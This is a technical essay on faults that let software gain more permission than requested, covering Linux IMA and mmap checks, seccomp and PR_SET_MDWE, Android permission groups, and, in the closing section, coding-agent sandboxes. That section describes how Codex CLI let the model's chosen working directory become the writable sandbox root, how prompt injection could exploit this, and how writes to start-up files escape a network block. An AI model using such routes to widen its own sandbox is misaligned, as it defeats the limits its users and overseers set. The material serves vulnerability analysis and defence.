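A company can use IMA's list to check its machines from a distance, a process called remote attestation. IMA adds each measurement to the list and to a running value in the machine's TPM, a security chip. The machine sends a server the list and a signed copy of the running value. The server recalculates the value from the list and compares it with the signed copy, so it can detect whether someone has removed or changed an entry.

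This check could not reveal the fault because when IMA failed to measure a file, it added nothing to the list or the chip, so the two still matched. The signature protects the record from tampering after IMA has made it, but the server relies on the kernel to record everything the policy requires. Repairing the kernel could not recover the missing entries, so an administrator cannot tell from a pre-fix list alone whether it was complete.

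After the repair, machines would start reporting files they had previously left out, and attestation servers might not be able to handle the new entries. A server that accepts only a known set of files could reject a machine that was running the same software as before the kernel update.

Sassu originally wrote that the fix might break existing systems. Zohar (2023), who maintained IMA, asked in *ima: Introduce MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT hook* whether the system or the attestation server was broken. In the next version of the patch, Sassu changed the text to refer to attestation servers. Zohar had also pointed out that a server could still verify the measurement list against the TPM no matter how many measurements the fix added, and that it should be checking for unknown files anyway. On this view, a server that failed after the update had been relying on an incomplete log.

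A second patch by Sassu added a policy rule, MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT, that measures a file only if the program explicitly requested execute access. An administrator whose server could not handle the new entries could switch to this rule to get the old list back. In the patch, Sassu discourages using the rule because measurements may be missing.

Sassu corrected MMAP_CHECK itself instead of offering the correct behaviour under a new name. A new name would have kept servers from receiving unexpected entries, but administrators would have had to learn about the fault and rewrite their policies to benefit from the repair, and many might never have noticed. With the existing name, some people's servers stopped accepting their machines, but they at least had a visible failure to investigate.

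Sassu marked the correction for older, stable kernels, but not the patch that added the new rule. If maintainers of an older kernel applied only the marked patch, their users would have received the extra entries with no easy way to turn them off.

The new rule appears in the integrity code tagged for Linux 6.3. One release later, the developers removed checkreqprot, which had offered a similar choice in SELinux. The difference in warning helps explain the two decisions. Users of checkreqprot had received three years of warnings, whereas the IMA developers were about to change the output of a log read by unknown servers, whose operators they had not warned.

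### Comparing the repairs

Horn could take this approach because nobody needs to run code from AIO's memory. Once the kernel could no longer make that memory executable, SELinux had nothing left to check, and the protection worked whichever security module a machine used. In 2024, Han reviewed the direct callers of do_mmap and found that the conditions for adding execute access to AIO memory still could not arise.

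A noexec mark would not have worked for remap_file_pages, which operates on files from any file system, including files that programs legitimately execute. Adding the missing check left the decision to the security policy. But it protected only that one call, and the locking problem showed that even one extra check could affect other parts of the kernel. The next developer to call do_mmap directly would also have to remember to add the check.

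Han therefore proposed a broader change. A new function would both add execute access and call the security hook, and do_mmap would apply exactly the permissions it received. Callers that needed the old compatibility behaviour would use the new function and so get the check, while those that called do_mmap directly would get neither the check nor the extra permission. This would have fixed remap_file_pages without a separate check, and so avoided the locking problem.

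The proposal would have removed the problem that affected AIO and remap_file_pages, where the caller's request looked harmless and the kernel then added execute permission. But a direct call from new kernel code could still skip the check and explicitly request memory that was both writable and executable, or map an ordinary file. Han described this risk in a code comment.

Stoakes (2024), in *mm: move the check of READ_IMPLIES_EXEC out of do_mmap()*, rejected the first version of Han's patch because Han had submitted it as an ordinary patch even though it conflicted with another proposed patch. Stoakes wanted speculative alternatives marked as requests for comment, and Han resubmitted it that way. Linux 6.12-rc6 used Shutemov's narrower fix, which still added execute permission inside do_mmap.

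The kernel already ran IMA's check at the right time, so Sassu's patch only had to pass IMA both the requested and the final permissions. This made MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT possible and prepared IMA to become an ordinary security module, as Sassu confirmed to a reviewer. However, each monitor's developers must still choose the correct value, and Cook's draft shows that they could easily choose the wrong one.

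Even the final value that the hook receives is a prediction, because do_mmap repeats the calculation after the check. Han found that the two results differ for some files on processors without the hardware that manages virtual memory. In those cases, the hook's value includes execute permission, but do_mmap does not make the memory executable. This difference can only cause a false alarm. If the code changed so that do_mmap added execute permission missing from the hook's value, the check would miss a violation.

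### Testing by reading the memory map

Linux lets a process inspect its own memory through a text file called /proc/self/maps. Each line describes one mapping and shows its permissions as letters, with r for read, w for write and x for execute. Horn used this file to check the AIO fix. The AIO line contained all three letters before the fix and no x afterwards.

The Linux Test Project, a shared collection of tests for the kernel, added an automatic test for this in 2017. Hrubis (2017) reviewed a version that August in *Test for CVE-2016-10044 mark AIO pseudo-fs noexec*. The test sets the compatibility flag, sets up AIO, searches the memory map for the AIO mapping, and fails if that mapping is executable.

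The test reads back the effective permissions, so it doesn't depend on how the kernel set them. It would still work if developers replaced the noexec mark with another fix, and it would detect the fault if a later change undid the mark. It also runs on machines without SELinux. A test that relied on SELinux refusing something would need a suitable policy, and its result would depend on that policy as well as the kernel.

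The test was useful soon after it was written. In *cve/cve-2016-10044.c: fix two errors*, a September 2017 exchange with Palethorpe (2017), Xiao Yang posted results from a kernel where AIO memory was still executable, a year after the fix. Yang was writing to report faults in the test. It did not release its AIO memory when it finished, so running it repeatedly could exhaust the system's limit.

Yang's revised patch also changed how the test finds the mapping. The original looked for the label "/[aio]" and stopped with an error if it was missing. The revision drops the slash, and if the test still can't find the mapping, it reports that the system's configuration is unsuitable. That is more accurate than calling the test broken, but someone reading a long list of results might take it for a harmless skip, even though the test hasn't checked the permissions.

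The test also checks only one mapping, so it could not have found the fault in remap_file_pages. A broader version could set the flag, try each system call that creates or rearranges memory, and search the whole map for anything both writable and executable. Someone would still have to list the calls, and could easily leave out a deprecated one.

Reading the memory map would not reveal the IMA fault, because the fault was in the log. A tester has to map a file and then look for it in the list of measurements, as Sassu did with his small program. *Add tests for MMAP_CHECK and MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT hooks* (Sassu, 2023) added this check to the tests for IMA's tools. The tests use a program that requests read access by default, and they check that MMAP_CHECK follows the permissions the kernel applied and that MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT follows the ones the program requested.

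## System-call filters that see only the arguments

Seccomp, Linux's mechanism for filtering system calls, checks a program's request when it first reaches the kernel, before the kernel has worked out which memory permissions it will apply. A seccomp filter therefore cannot detect execute permission that the kernel adds afterwards. The kernel calls SELinux later, once it has worked out those permissions. Seccomp filters also block some harmless requests because they lack information about the memory involved. This second problem led developers to build a memory control into the kernel itself in 2023.

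### What a filter receives

After a process installs a filter, the kernel runs it on each system call the process makes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter is a small program that receives the system call's number, the values of its arguments and some metadata, including the processor architecture. The filter's result determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or ends the process. Child processes run under the same filter. If a process has several filters and their results differ, the kernel follows the strictest one.

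A filter can't read the program's memory. When a program opens a file, for example, it passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name. The filter receives the address but not the name, so it can't distinguish a harmless file from the password file. It also keeps no record of earlier calls and doesn't receive the current permissions of the memory that a call would change.

Seccomp's designers deliberately kept filters from reading the program's memory, because older tools that intercepted system calls were open to the race between check and use. A seccomp filter avoids this race by examining only the argument values, which the program cannot change after making the call. Unlike the LSM hooks, the filter runs at the kernel's boundary.

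This is enough for seccomp's original purpose, which is to reduce the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach. Most programs never use many of the system calls available to them, and any of those calls may contain a bug, so a filter refuses them. It can usually do this from the call number, although it must also check the architecture, because the same number can mean different calls under different calling conventions. The Linux kernel documentation warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other protections, possibly including a security module. A rule such as W^X is harder for a filter to enforce because the rule depends on what the call will do to the memory.

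A filter can also pass a call to a supervisor, a separate process that may have permission to read the caller's memory. The supervisor must copy anything it reads before deciding, or it reintroduces the race. It could also look up the caller's flags and existing mappings, but it would then be predicting the kernel's result from a state that might change before the kernel acts.

### The calls that systemd refused

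The service manager systemd, which starts background services on most Linux distributions, used a seccomp filter to enforce a rule close to W^X. An administrator turns the rule on for a service with the setting MemoryDenyWriteExecute, available since systemd 231 according to the security guide Linux Audit. The manual text in *shared/seccomp*, a later change to systemd, lists the requests that the filter refuses:

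- mmap, if the program requests both write and execute access
- mprotect, if the program requests execute access
- pkey_mprotect, a variant of mprotect that also assigns a protection key to the memory, if the program requests execute access
- shmat, which attaches memory shared between processes, if the program requests execute access

The filter originally covered fewer system calls. systemd's developers added shmat because programs could use it to create memory that was both writable and executable. The filter also missed pkey_mprotect, as a bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, shows. A tester ran a service with the setting on, and the service used pkey_mprotect to request read, write and execute access. The call succeeded until the tester upgraded systemd. The filter had handled mprotect correctly, but its developers also had to think of every other call that could produce the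 same result.

Even a filter that checks every relevant call would miss execute permission added by the kernel. If a process with READ_IMPLIES_EXEC set calls mmap with read and write access, the filter sees no execute bit and allows the call, and the kernel then adds one. An mprotect call that requests only read access gets past the filter in the same way.

A filter rule for mmap cannot check the flag, because the flag belongs to the process and is not among the call's arguments. The filter could avoid the problem by refusing every request for readable memory, but then hardly any program would run.

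### Locking the compatibility flags

A filter can still stop a process from setting the flag. A process sets it by calling the function personality with the new flags as the argument. The filter receives that value directly, so it can decide whether to allow the call. This is the second of the two general repairs, which changes the system's state so that the kernel cannot widen a request.

In systemd, an administrator can apply this repair with the setting LockPersonality. It prevents a service from changing its flags from the default, or from another value that the administrator has chosen. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has a default seccomp profile that allows personality with only five values:

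| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0x0 | Normal Linux behaviour |
| 0x8 | Behaviour of a 32-bit system |
| 0x20000 | Report a kernel version number beginning with 2.6 |
| 0x20008 | Both of the previous two |
| 0xffffffff | Return the current flags without changing them |

READ_IMPLIES_EXEC has the value 0x400000, and none of the first four values includes that bit. The last has every bit set, but the kernel treats it as a request to read the current flags. One advantage of listing exact values is that the list can allow this harmless query, whereas a filter that refused any value containing 0x400000 would block it.

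When the flag is locked off, the MemoryDenyWriteExecute filter correctly allows a request for read and write access. The lock also protects against widening permissions through calls the filter does not list, such as io_setup and remap_file_pages.

The lock does not clear flags that the service has inherited, so whatever starts the service must already have the right flags. It also cannot stop the kernel from setting READ_IMPLIES_EXEC for old 32-bit programs, because the kernel does this without a call to personality that the filter could block.

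Programs that rely on other compatibility flags may malfunction. For example, a debugger often uses personality to turn off address randomisation, so that a program's memory layout is the same on every run. That flag, 0x40000, is not on Docker's list, so a debugger in a container with the default profile cannot set it.

### A false refusal on Arm processors

The MemoryDenyWriteExecute filter refused any mprotect request for execute access, whether or not the memory was writable. Gouly (2023), in *[PATCH v2 0/2] mm*, traces this broad rule to the filter's lack of memory between calls. A program can turn data into code in three steps:

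1. It maps memory with write access and puts machine code there.
2. It uses mprotect to make the memory read-only.
3. It uses mprotect again to make the memory executable.

None of these requests is for write and execute access together. The third is dangerous because the memory was once writable, but a filter can't detect that from the arguments, so systemd's developers made theirs refuse every request like the third.

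On 64-bit Arm processors, this interfered with another security feature, Branch Target Identification (BTI). An attacker who cannot inject code may instead make a program jump into the middle of its own code and run pieces of it out of order. When BTI is on for a page of memory, the processor lets indirect jumps (those whose destination the program computes as it runs) land only at marked places.

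The dynamic loader, which prepares a program and its libraries to run, turns BTI on with mprotect after the code is in memory. Because mprotect replaces all of a page's permissions, the loader has to request execute access again along with BTI. The filter rejected the call because it included execute access, even though the memory was already executable and adding BTI would have made it safer.

For a library, the loader could work around the refusal by removing the mapping and creating a new one with BTI turned on from the start. This failed for the main program because the new mapping requires an open file, and the loader does not have that program's file open.

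Unlike in the umask example, where the kernel removed permissions after the request, the kernel here would have applied exactly what the loader requested. The filter wrongly refused the request because it lacked the memory's old permissions and so could not distinguish a program gaining execute access from one that already had it. A monitor that received only the final permissions would have had the same problem.

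### Moving the rule into the kernel

Marinas (2022), in *[PATCH RFC 0/4] mm, arm64*, proposed that the kernel enforce the rule, since it already has a record of each mapping. The kernel would mark any mapping that had ever been writable and refuse to make it executable. A process would turn the rule on with a new personality flag. Catalin Marinas, an engineer at Arm, modelled the flag on READ_IMPLIES_EXEC.

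This design could distinguish the loader's request from the three-step sequence, but it worked only on 64-bit systems, and the extra mark prevented the kernel from merging some neighbouring mappings. Because personality accepts unknown flags without an error, Marinas also had to add a separate way for programs to learn whether the kernel supported the new flag.

The design was also looser than systemd's filter in one case, because it let a program make memory executable if that memory had only ever been readable. Eight days later, Marinas (2022) suggested dropping the record of past write access if the aim was a direct replacement for the filter.

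Gouly (2022), in *[PATCH v1 0/2] mm*, followed that suggestion and replaced the personality flag with PR_SET_MDWE, a new option for the existing prctl function. Kees Cook reviewed the patch and wanted the kernel to refuse attempts to turn the option off. A process can clear its own personality flags, so an attacker might have been able to remove the restriction under the earlier design. The final version adopted Cook's rule, and the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_MDWE(2const)* states that a process cannot change the protection bits once it has set them. Linux 6.3 introduced the control in 2023.

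### What PR_SET_MDWE tests

Let o be the permissions that a mapping has now and e the permissions that the kernel is about to give it. In Gouly's code, the kernel refuses the change in two cases:

- e includes both write and execute access.
- e includes execute access and o does not.

A new mapping has no old permissions, so only the first test can refuse it.

Together the two tests block the three-step sequence without recording past write access. Memory that isn't executable can never become executable, and executable memory cannot become writable while it stays executable. A program may give up execute access to a mapping in order to write to it, but cannot then regain that access. The loader's BTI request passes both tests because the memory is already executable and the request does not include write access.

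The kernel applies the first test in mmap_region, a function that do_mmap calls after it has added any implied execute permission. The test therefore uses the permissions the kernel is about to apply, and its answers differ from those of systemd's filter:

| Request | Permissions the kernel would apply | systemd's filter | PR_SET_MDWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memory with read and write access | Read, write | Allows | Allows |
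| The same request with READ_IMPLIES_EXEC set | Read, write, execute | Allows | Refuses |
| BTI added to code that is already executable | Read, execute, BTI | Refuses | Allows |

The filter misses a violation in the second row and raises a false alarm in the third. The tests published with the patch cover the BTI case but not a process with READ_IMPLIES_EXEC set, so the kernel's refusal in the second row is inferred from the order of the steps in its code.

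Because do_mmap always calls mmap_region, kernel developers don't have to list the system calls that can create memory mappings. Even remap_file_pages, which bypassed SELinux until 2024, went through mmap_region, so a process that had set PR_SET_MDWE should have been protected before Han's fix. The check compares a few bits without taking a lock, so it also avoids the deadlock that followed Han's first fix.

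### What it leaves out

Turning on the control does not change memory that is already both writable and executable. This should rarely matter for services, because Marinas expected a manager such as systemd to turn it on before starting the program, which inherits the setting.

David Hildenbrand, another kernel developer, asked about /proc/self/mem, a file through which a process can write to its own memory. Marinas replied that the patch did not cover it. He thought such writes also worked under systemd's filter, though he had not tried it.

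A program can also map the same file twice, once for writing and once for execution. Neither mapping has both permissions, so both pass the tests, but code written through the first can run from the second. Linux Audit advises administrators who use MemoryDenyWriteExecute to also block the shared directory /dev/shm and the system call memfd_create, which can both provide files to map this way. The kernel control has the same gap, so the advice should apply to it too.

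In his review, Cook also raised the case of a program placing a new executable mapping over non-executable memory. One of the patch's tests passes only if the kernel refuses an executable mapping at a fixed address. The posted code would allow it because the kernel compares the new mapping only with itself, not with the memory it replaces. The risk is small because the new mapping replaces the old contents, so data the program had written there does not become code.

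These omissions matter less if the control is meant to prevent accidents. Marinas said it was for "catching inadvertent write|exec mappings" and accepted that it would not stop a program determined to create them. An attacker who has taken over a service is closer to the determined program. Against that threat, the control is one obstacle among several, and a system may still need SELinux's file permissions to restrict which files a process can execute.

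The new control still refuses some requests that a more precise rule would allow. Memory that has only ever been readable cannot become executable, even if nobody has written to it. This is because Topi Miettinen, who was adapting systemd to the control, wanted its first version to stay close to the filter. Hildenbrand suggested that the kernel permanently rule out execute access only for memory that starts out writable. Marinas thought this would be a useful additional option later.

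Programs that generate code while they run, such as many JavaScript engines, may also fail under either version, as may programs that need an executable stack. systemd's *update MemoryDenyWriteExecute description for executable stacks* added a warning about executable stacks to the manual and noted that the filter applies to libraries as well. Because child processes inherit the control, it can also cause problems for a program that neither generates code nor needs an executable stack but starts others that do. In July, *MDWE without inheritance* (Revest, 2023) proposed a form of the control that child processes would not inherit.

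While kernel developers were still discussing PR_SET_MDWE, Miettinen drafted a change to make systemd use it. On kernels older than 6.3, administrators still have to rely on the filter, and they also need LockPersonality to stop a service from setting READ_IMPLIES_EXEC.

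## Android permissions granted without a separate request to the user

A seccomp filter decides from the arguments of a system call. On an Android phone, the user is the monitor for many decisions about private data, and decides from only a short dialog describing the request. For example, when an app first tries to read the contact list, Android has the user allow or deny access. But since Android 6.0, released in October 2015, one approval has often covered several permissions, including some that the developer added in a later update.

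### Permission groups

Every Android app includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app may use. Android sorts most permissions by risk, according to *Permissions on Android* from Google's Android Developers. It grants "normal" permissions, such as internet access, when the user installs the app. "Dangerous" permissions, also called runtime permissions, give access to private data or more powerful actions and require the user's approval.

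Up to Android 5.1, users had to approve all of an app's dangerous permissions before installing it. If an update added one, Android would not install the update until the user accepted the new permission. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) report in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* that some users approved the new list without thinking about it, while others refused and kept an outdated version. They also report that, to avoid asking again, developers often had the first release request permissions the app did not yet use.

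Android 6.0 introduced a dialog that appears when an app first needs a dangerous permission. To limit the number of dialogs, Google put these permissions into nine groups. The SMS group included reading, receiving and sending text messages. The phone group included reading the phone's status, making calls and reading the call history. Once a user approved one permission in a group, Android granted the others without another dialog.

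When it granted them depended on the app's target version, the Android version for which the developer built the app. Developers write it as an API level, and newer phones use it to decide which old behaviours to keep. In its notes on Android 8.0, Android Developers gives the example of an app that lists both reading and writing shared storage in its manifest but requests only reading:

| Target version | After the user approves reading | If the app later requests writing |
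|---|---|---|
| API level 25 or lower | The app can read and write | It already has the permission |
| API level 26 (Android 8.0) or higher | The app can only read | Android grants it without a dialog |

Google called the behaviour in the first row incorrect and fixed it for apps that target Android 8.0 or higher. Some software had come to depend on it. In *Android*, a bug report for the app-building toolkit Titanium, Banev (2018) explains that the toolkit's storage function had to request both permissions after the fix. Users still saw only one dialog.

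In the model e = T(r, s), the request r is a single permission, and s includes the app's target version and the groups that the user has already approved. An update can change r long after the user approved a group. To demonstrate this, Calciati and colleagues modified BirthDayDroid, an open-source app that reads the contact list to remind people of birthdays. Their update also requested GET_ACCOUNTS, which was in the contacts group, and contained code to send the user's account list to their server. Android granted the permission automatically. Phones also install most updates automatically, so a user might never have learned of the change.

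### The 2020 study

Calciati and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in published apps. They collected 2,865,553 releases from ApkPure, an independent app store, and AndroZoo, a research archive. From AndroZoo, they took only apps that had been on Google Play. They excluded the 12% of releases that targeted versions before Android 6.0, because those used the old install-time approval.

The researchers compared each release's manifest with that of the closest earlier release in their collection. They counted a new dangerous permission as automatically granted if the earlier manifest already listed another permission from the same group. They found at least one such permission in 2,135 ApkPure apps (about 17%) and 55,442 AndroZoo apps (about 7%). The paper's summary gives only the 17% figure, which comes from ApkPure, the much smaller collection.

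Many of these additions gave the app no new access. In AndroZoo, 39,737 apps added permission to read storage when they could already write to it. According to Google's reference documentation, as quoted in Mozilla's *Review Permissions usage for Android 8 behaviour changes*, an app that declares write access implicitly has read access. Calciati and colleagues left these cases out of their charts but apparently not out of their totals. The additions in the AndroZoo chart total only about 24,000, which suggests that more than half of the 55,442 apps gained no new access from the permissions they added.

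The remaining additions often gave apps substantially more access. In AndroZoo, 2,817 apps went from having access to approximate location to having access to precise location, and thousands of others gained the ability to make calls or read contacts. The researchers analysed the apps' code and found that at least 56% of the automatically granted permissions protected something the app could reach when it ran.

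The researchers also ran 400 app files by hand and closely inspected a few dozen of the most suspicious. Good Habit, a children's quiz, requested GET_ACCOUNTS in one release and added READ_CONTACTS two days later. It then sent the phone's whole contact list to a server. A keyboard app with more than 100 million installations used its existing access to the phone's status to obtain the call history, and contained code to upload it. The researchers had to start that part of the app deliberately because they could not reach it from the main screen.

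These cases show that developers could abuse the rule, but not how many did, because the researchers had picked the most suspicious apps. The researchers may also have missed leaks, since some apps refuse to send data through the kind of proxy they used to inspect traffic. They did not observe any users, and their count assumes that the user had approved the earlier permission. A user who had refused it would have seen a dialog for the new one.

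### Changes since Android 9

The results cover apps built for Android 6 to 9, with a few for a preview of Android 10. Google had already started to divide the riskiest permission groups. Android 9 moved the call history out of the phone group, so apps could no longer gain access to it the way the keyboard app had. In October 2018, Google Play also restricted text message and call history permissions to apps the user had chosen as the default for messages, calls or assistance.

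*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) found that automatic additions in these two groups fell by 80% between 2017 and 2020. Either change could explain much of the drop, but they came too close together to separate their effects. The store's rule did not apply to apps from other stores.

Later versions gave users more control without removing the rule about groups. Android 11 added one-time approval and began to withdraw permissions from apps targeting that version if the user had not opened them for a few months. For apps that target it, Android 13 replaced the permission to read shared storage with separate permissions for images, video and audio.

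Akanji and colleagues confirmed this on phones running Android 16. For each of nine permission groups, they installed a test app, approved one permission and then installed an update that added another from the same group. Android granted the new permission every time, with no dialog or notification. They also compared manifests from 2,244,575 apps and found that 381,026 of them, again 17%, had added a permission within a group they already used.

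The two studies used different collections and periods, so the matching percentages are not proof that nothing had changed. The newer figure has some of the same weaknesses as the old one. Nearly a fifth of the additions it counts are again cases where an app that could already write to storage added permission to read it. For 23% of the affected apps, the two releases came from different stores, so a user might never have updated from one to the other.

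Google has continued to add permissions to existing groups. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 Beta Introduces the Contact Picker and the Local Network Permission* (2026) reported in February on a new permission for reaching other devices on the user's network, such as computers and smart-home equipment. Google put it in the "nearby devices" group. Android Developers' *Local network permission* says that users who have already approved Bluetooth access for an app will not see another dialog. Someone who let an app connect to headphones before the new permission existed may therefore have also given it access to their home network.

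### What Google tells developers

Google's Android Developers page *Request runtime permissions* advises developers to check for each permission every time they need it, and to request it if it is missing, rather than rely on permission groups. Permissions can change groups without notice, so an app that depends on an automatic grant may stop working.

Android's engineers also made the groups harder to look up. The e Foundation, which maintains a phone system based on Android, publishes a copy of a change that removed the group from the definition of READ_CONTACTS. Developers had assumed that the grouping would never change and written code that depended on it. Another e Foundation copy lists the local network permission's group as "UNDEFINED". Leaving groups out of the definitions discourages developers from relying on them, but it also prevents a reviewer from predicting automatic grants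 from the definitions alone.

Moving a permission to a different group could have widened the access of apps that already had it, because Android might have treated the user as having approved everything in the new group. A fix in code mirrored by the e Foundation prevents this by revoking the permission when its group changes. The user then has to approve the permission again, but this is a minor inconvenience compared with accidentally granting a whole group.

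### Split permissions

An app can also receive a permission that its manifest does not list. This happens when Google splits a permission into narrower ones, because an app built before the split could not have requested the new ones.

Before Android 10 (API level 29), an app that could read the phone's location while in use could also read it in the background. Since Android 10, background access has required a separate permission, ACCESS_BACKGROUND_LOCATION. A family location app written for Android 9 would not have listed that permission. If Android had required it to, the app could have stopped working in the background as soon as the user upgraded the phone.

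Android keeps a list of split permissions. In the e Foundation's mirror of the code, each entry contains the original permission, the new ones and a target version. If an app requests the original permission and targets an older version than the one in the entry, Android adds the new permissions itself. Moltmann explains in *Add PermissionManager exposing SPLIT_PERMISSIONS* that app developers should behave as if split permissions did not exist. He moved the list to a single place so that the parts of Android that install apps and manage permissions would use the same one.

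Build tools can make similar additions. Unity's documentation for version 6.3 of its game engine explains how to trace unexpected permissions, using the example of an app that targets an API level below 4. Gradle adds READ_PHONE_STATE to the app's manifest, and the build log labels the permission "IMPLIED" and gives the old target version as the reason. In this case, the finished manifest lists the permission, but the one the developer wrote does not.

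The compatibility argument is similar to the one for READ_IMPLIES_EXEC, since in both cases an old program could not have stated what it needed. A split permission normally lets an app keep doing what it could do before, so the app gets more access than its manifest requests but no more than it had on the older version of Android. The argument is weaker because developers choose which version their app targets. Calciati and colleagues found that an app targeting an older version could still list a user's accounts without consent on Android 8.1, even though Google had ended this for apps targeting Android 8.0.

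### Fewer prompts or more accurate consent

The argument for permission groups is that the old install screen failed because people who see too many requests stop reading them. A dialog about "contacts" is also easier to understand than separate ones about reading contacts, changing them and listing accounts. Calciati and colleagues accept that groups made permissions easier to use, and cite research in which most users preferred the new system. Most apps that benefit from the rule also seem harmless. In the 2026 study, at least 20 antivirus programs flagged 1.6% of the apps that had added permissions within a group, compared with 1.3% of all the apps examined.

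Google grouped permissions by subject, but permissions on the same subject can carry very different risks. Akanji and colleagues give the example of an app that reads text messages to find login codes. An update could add permission to send messages, and anyone who took over the app could then run up charges on the user's phone bill. The user agreed only to let the app read messages, and it is hard to see how that could count as consent to sending them.

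Google could keep the permission groups and still tell users about additions. Akanji and colleagues built an app that compares each update's permissions with those of the previous version and notifies the user when Android has silently granted a new one. On a phone with 214 apps, it reported 23 additions in 96 days, or about one every four days. That is a small burden, but the trial involved only one phone and did not test whether people would read the notifications or act on them. The notification is a form of read-back, so the app already has the permission when the user learns about it. Calciati and colleagues suggested showing an alert when the app uses the new permission, which would avoid bothering users about permissions that an app never uses.

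Abolishing groups would also add dialogs when users first set up an app, which these figures don't include. A reasonable compromise would be to ask again only when an added permission carries a new kind of risk, such as sending messages or reading the call history. Google did something similar when it split the phone group, but only for that group. Consent to an AI agent's tools involves the same choice between frequent questions and broad approvals.

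### What users and reviewers can see

Android displays permissions in several places, and they differ in how much they reveal:

| Where | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| App store page | The permissions Android grants at installation | Whether the user has approved any runtime permissions |
| Dialog | The group the request belongs to | Other permissions in the group that Android may grant later |
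| Settings page | Whether a group is on or off | Which permissions in the group the app has |
| Android's package listing | Each permission separately | Access the app obtains through other apps |

The permission dialog can be more precise than the settings page. On Android 16, when an app requests access only to images, Android shows a dialog about photos, but the settings page has one switch for "Photos and videos". If an app update adds video access, the user can't revoke it without also revoking access to photos. *Towards a certified reference monitor of the Android 10 permission system* (2020) presents a mathematical model of Android's permission rules, with a proof that revoking a group revokes every permission in it. In this model, Android can automatically grant a permission to an app that currently has no others in the group, so a complete list of an app's permissions is not always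 enough to predict the next automatic grant.

The package listing, which apps and developers' tools can read but few users will ever look at, comes closest to showing the effective permissions. According to Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2023), the listing has included the flag REQUESTED_PERMISSION_IMPLICIT since API level 34, which lets a reviewer distinguish a permission that Android added from one that the manifest requested.

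The listing can still understate what an app is able to do. A developer can define a custom permission to protect data that one app shares with others. Unless the developer chooses a stricter level, Android grants this permission to any app that requests it, without a dialog or an entry in the settings. If the sharing app has copied the user's contacts into that data, another app can read them without the contacts permission.

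Akanji and colleagues tested 39 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app exposed sensitive data in this way. For each pair, they wrote a small app with no dangerous permissions, and all 39 retrieved the data. Android's access log recorded the protected reads under the app that had shared the data, so someone checking the log would not have found the app that received it. After the researchers reported the problem, 14 developers confirmed that they had fixed their apps.

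## Coding-agent sandboxes whose actual limits differed from their settings

Users of a coding agent, an AI agent that edits source code and runs commands on a developer's computer, can set many of its limits in a settings file. The operating system can't enforce these settings directly, so the agent's software translates them into rules that it can enforce. In 2025, developers fixed faults in the translation code of two products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime. Both faults could give commands more access than the settings allowed, even though the operating system correctly enforced the rules it received.

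### From a setting to operating-system rules

Codex CLI is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, users commonly choose between three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the project folder. The third mode, danger-full-access, removes the sandbox. The sandbox's limits also apply to programs that a command starts, such as a test runner.

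Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, outlines how Codex applies the chosen mode:

1. Codex reads the mode from the command line or the settings file and turns it into an internal policy.
2. It passes the policy to a driver, the part of its code written for the user's operating system.
3. The driver translates the policy into that system's own rules. On Linux, for example, it can make the whole file system read-only and then make the current folder writable.
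4. The operating system runs the command under those rules.

The macOS driver writes rules for Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The Linux driver now uses seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the file system.

Limits can widen in step 3 because the policy and the operating system describe permissions in different terms. This is partly why OpenAI rejected one design for Codex on Windows. Windows can assign integrity levels to files and processes, and it stops a low-integrity process from writing to files with a higher level. OpenAI considered running Codex at low integrity and giving the project folder the same label. But the label would have opened the folder to other low-integrity processes, when the user meant to give access only to Codex.

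Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, restricts shell commands with sandbox-runtime, an open-source package Anthropic built on bubblewrap and Seatbelt. Users specify which folders the commands can write to and which internet domains the commands can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, these limits don't cover Claude Code's own file and web tools, local MCP servers, or hooks, which are commands that users set to run automatically at certain points. A list of allowed domains therefore doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages.

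Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands may not run even when it is turned on. According to Anthropic, if a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can make it stop instead by turning on a separate setting, failIfUnavailable.

### A writable folder chosen by the model

When the model runs a command through Codex, it can set the working directory, the folder where the command starts. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could also use that folder as the sandbox's writable root, the top folder of the area where the sandbox lets commands change files.

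Miggo's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), an automated analysis published by a security company, traces the fault to a single variable that served both purposes. Shared code passed this variable to the macOS and Linux drivers, so both systems were affected. Suppose a user starts Codex in a folder named "shop" and the model asks to run a command in a neighbouring folder named "notes":

| | Versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | Version 0.39.0 |
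|---|---|---|
| Folder where the command starts | notes | notes |
| Folder where the sandbox allows writing | notes | shop |

In the formula e = T(r, s), the request r is the workspace-write setting, and s includes the folder that counts as the workspace. The setting stayed the same throughout the session, but the AI model could change s with each tool call, so someone reviewing the settings file would have found nothing wrong.

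The fault could occur without an attacker, since an ordinary task may involve running a command in another folder. An attacker could also have exploited it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or source file. Approval prompts would probably not have helped. In its default mode, Codex requires approval to edit files outside the workspace but not to run commands inside the sandbox. Once the sandbox had moved to the new folder, a command could write there without leaving the sandbox.

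According to NVD, the fault let commands write files anywhere the Codex process had permission to write, but it did not affect the block on network access. That block is an on/off setting that does not depend on a folder, and on Linux at the time it also used a separate mechanism from the file restrictions. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Codex as restricting files with Landlock, a Linux feature for limiting a process's file access, and the network with seccomp.

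However, the network block offered only limited protection. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a command with unrestricted write access can change files that other programs later run, such as a shell's start-up file. If one of those programs runs outside the sandbox, it can use the network normally.

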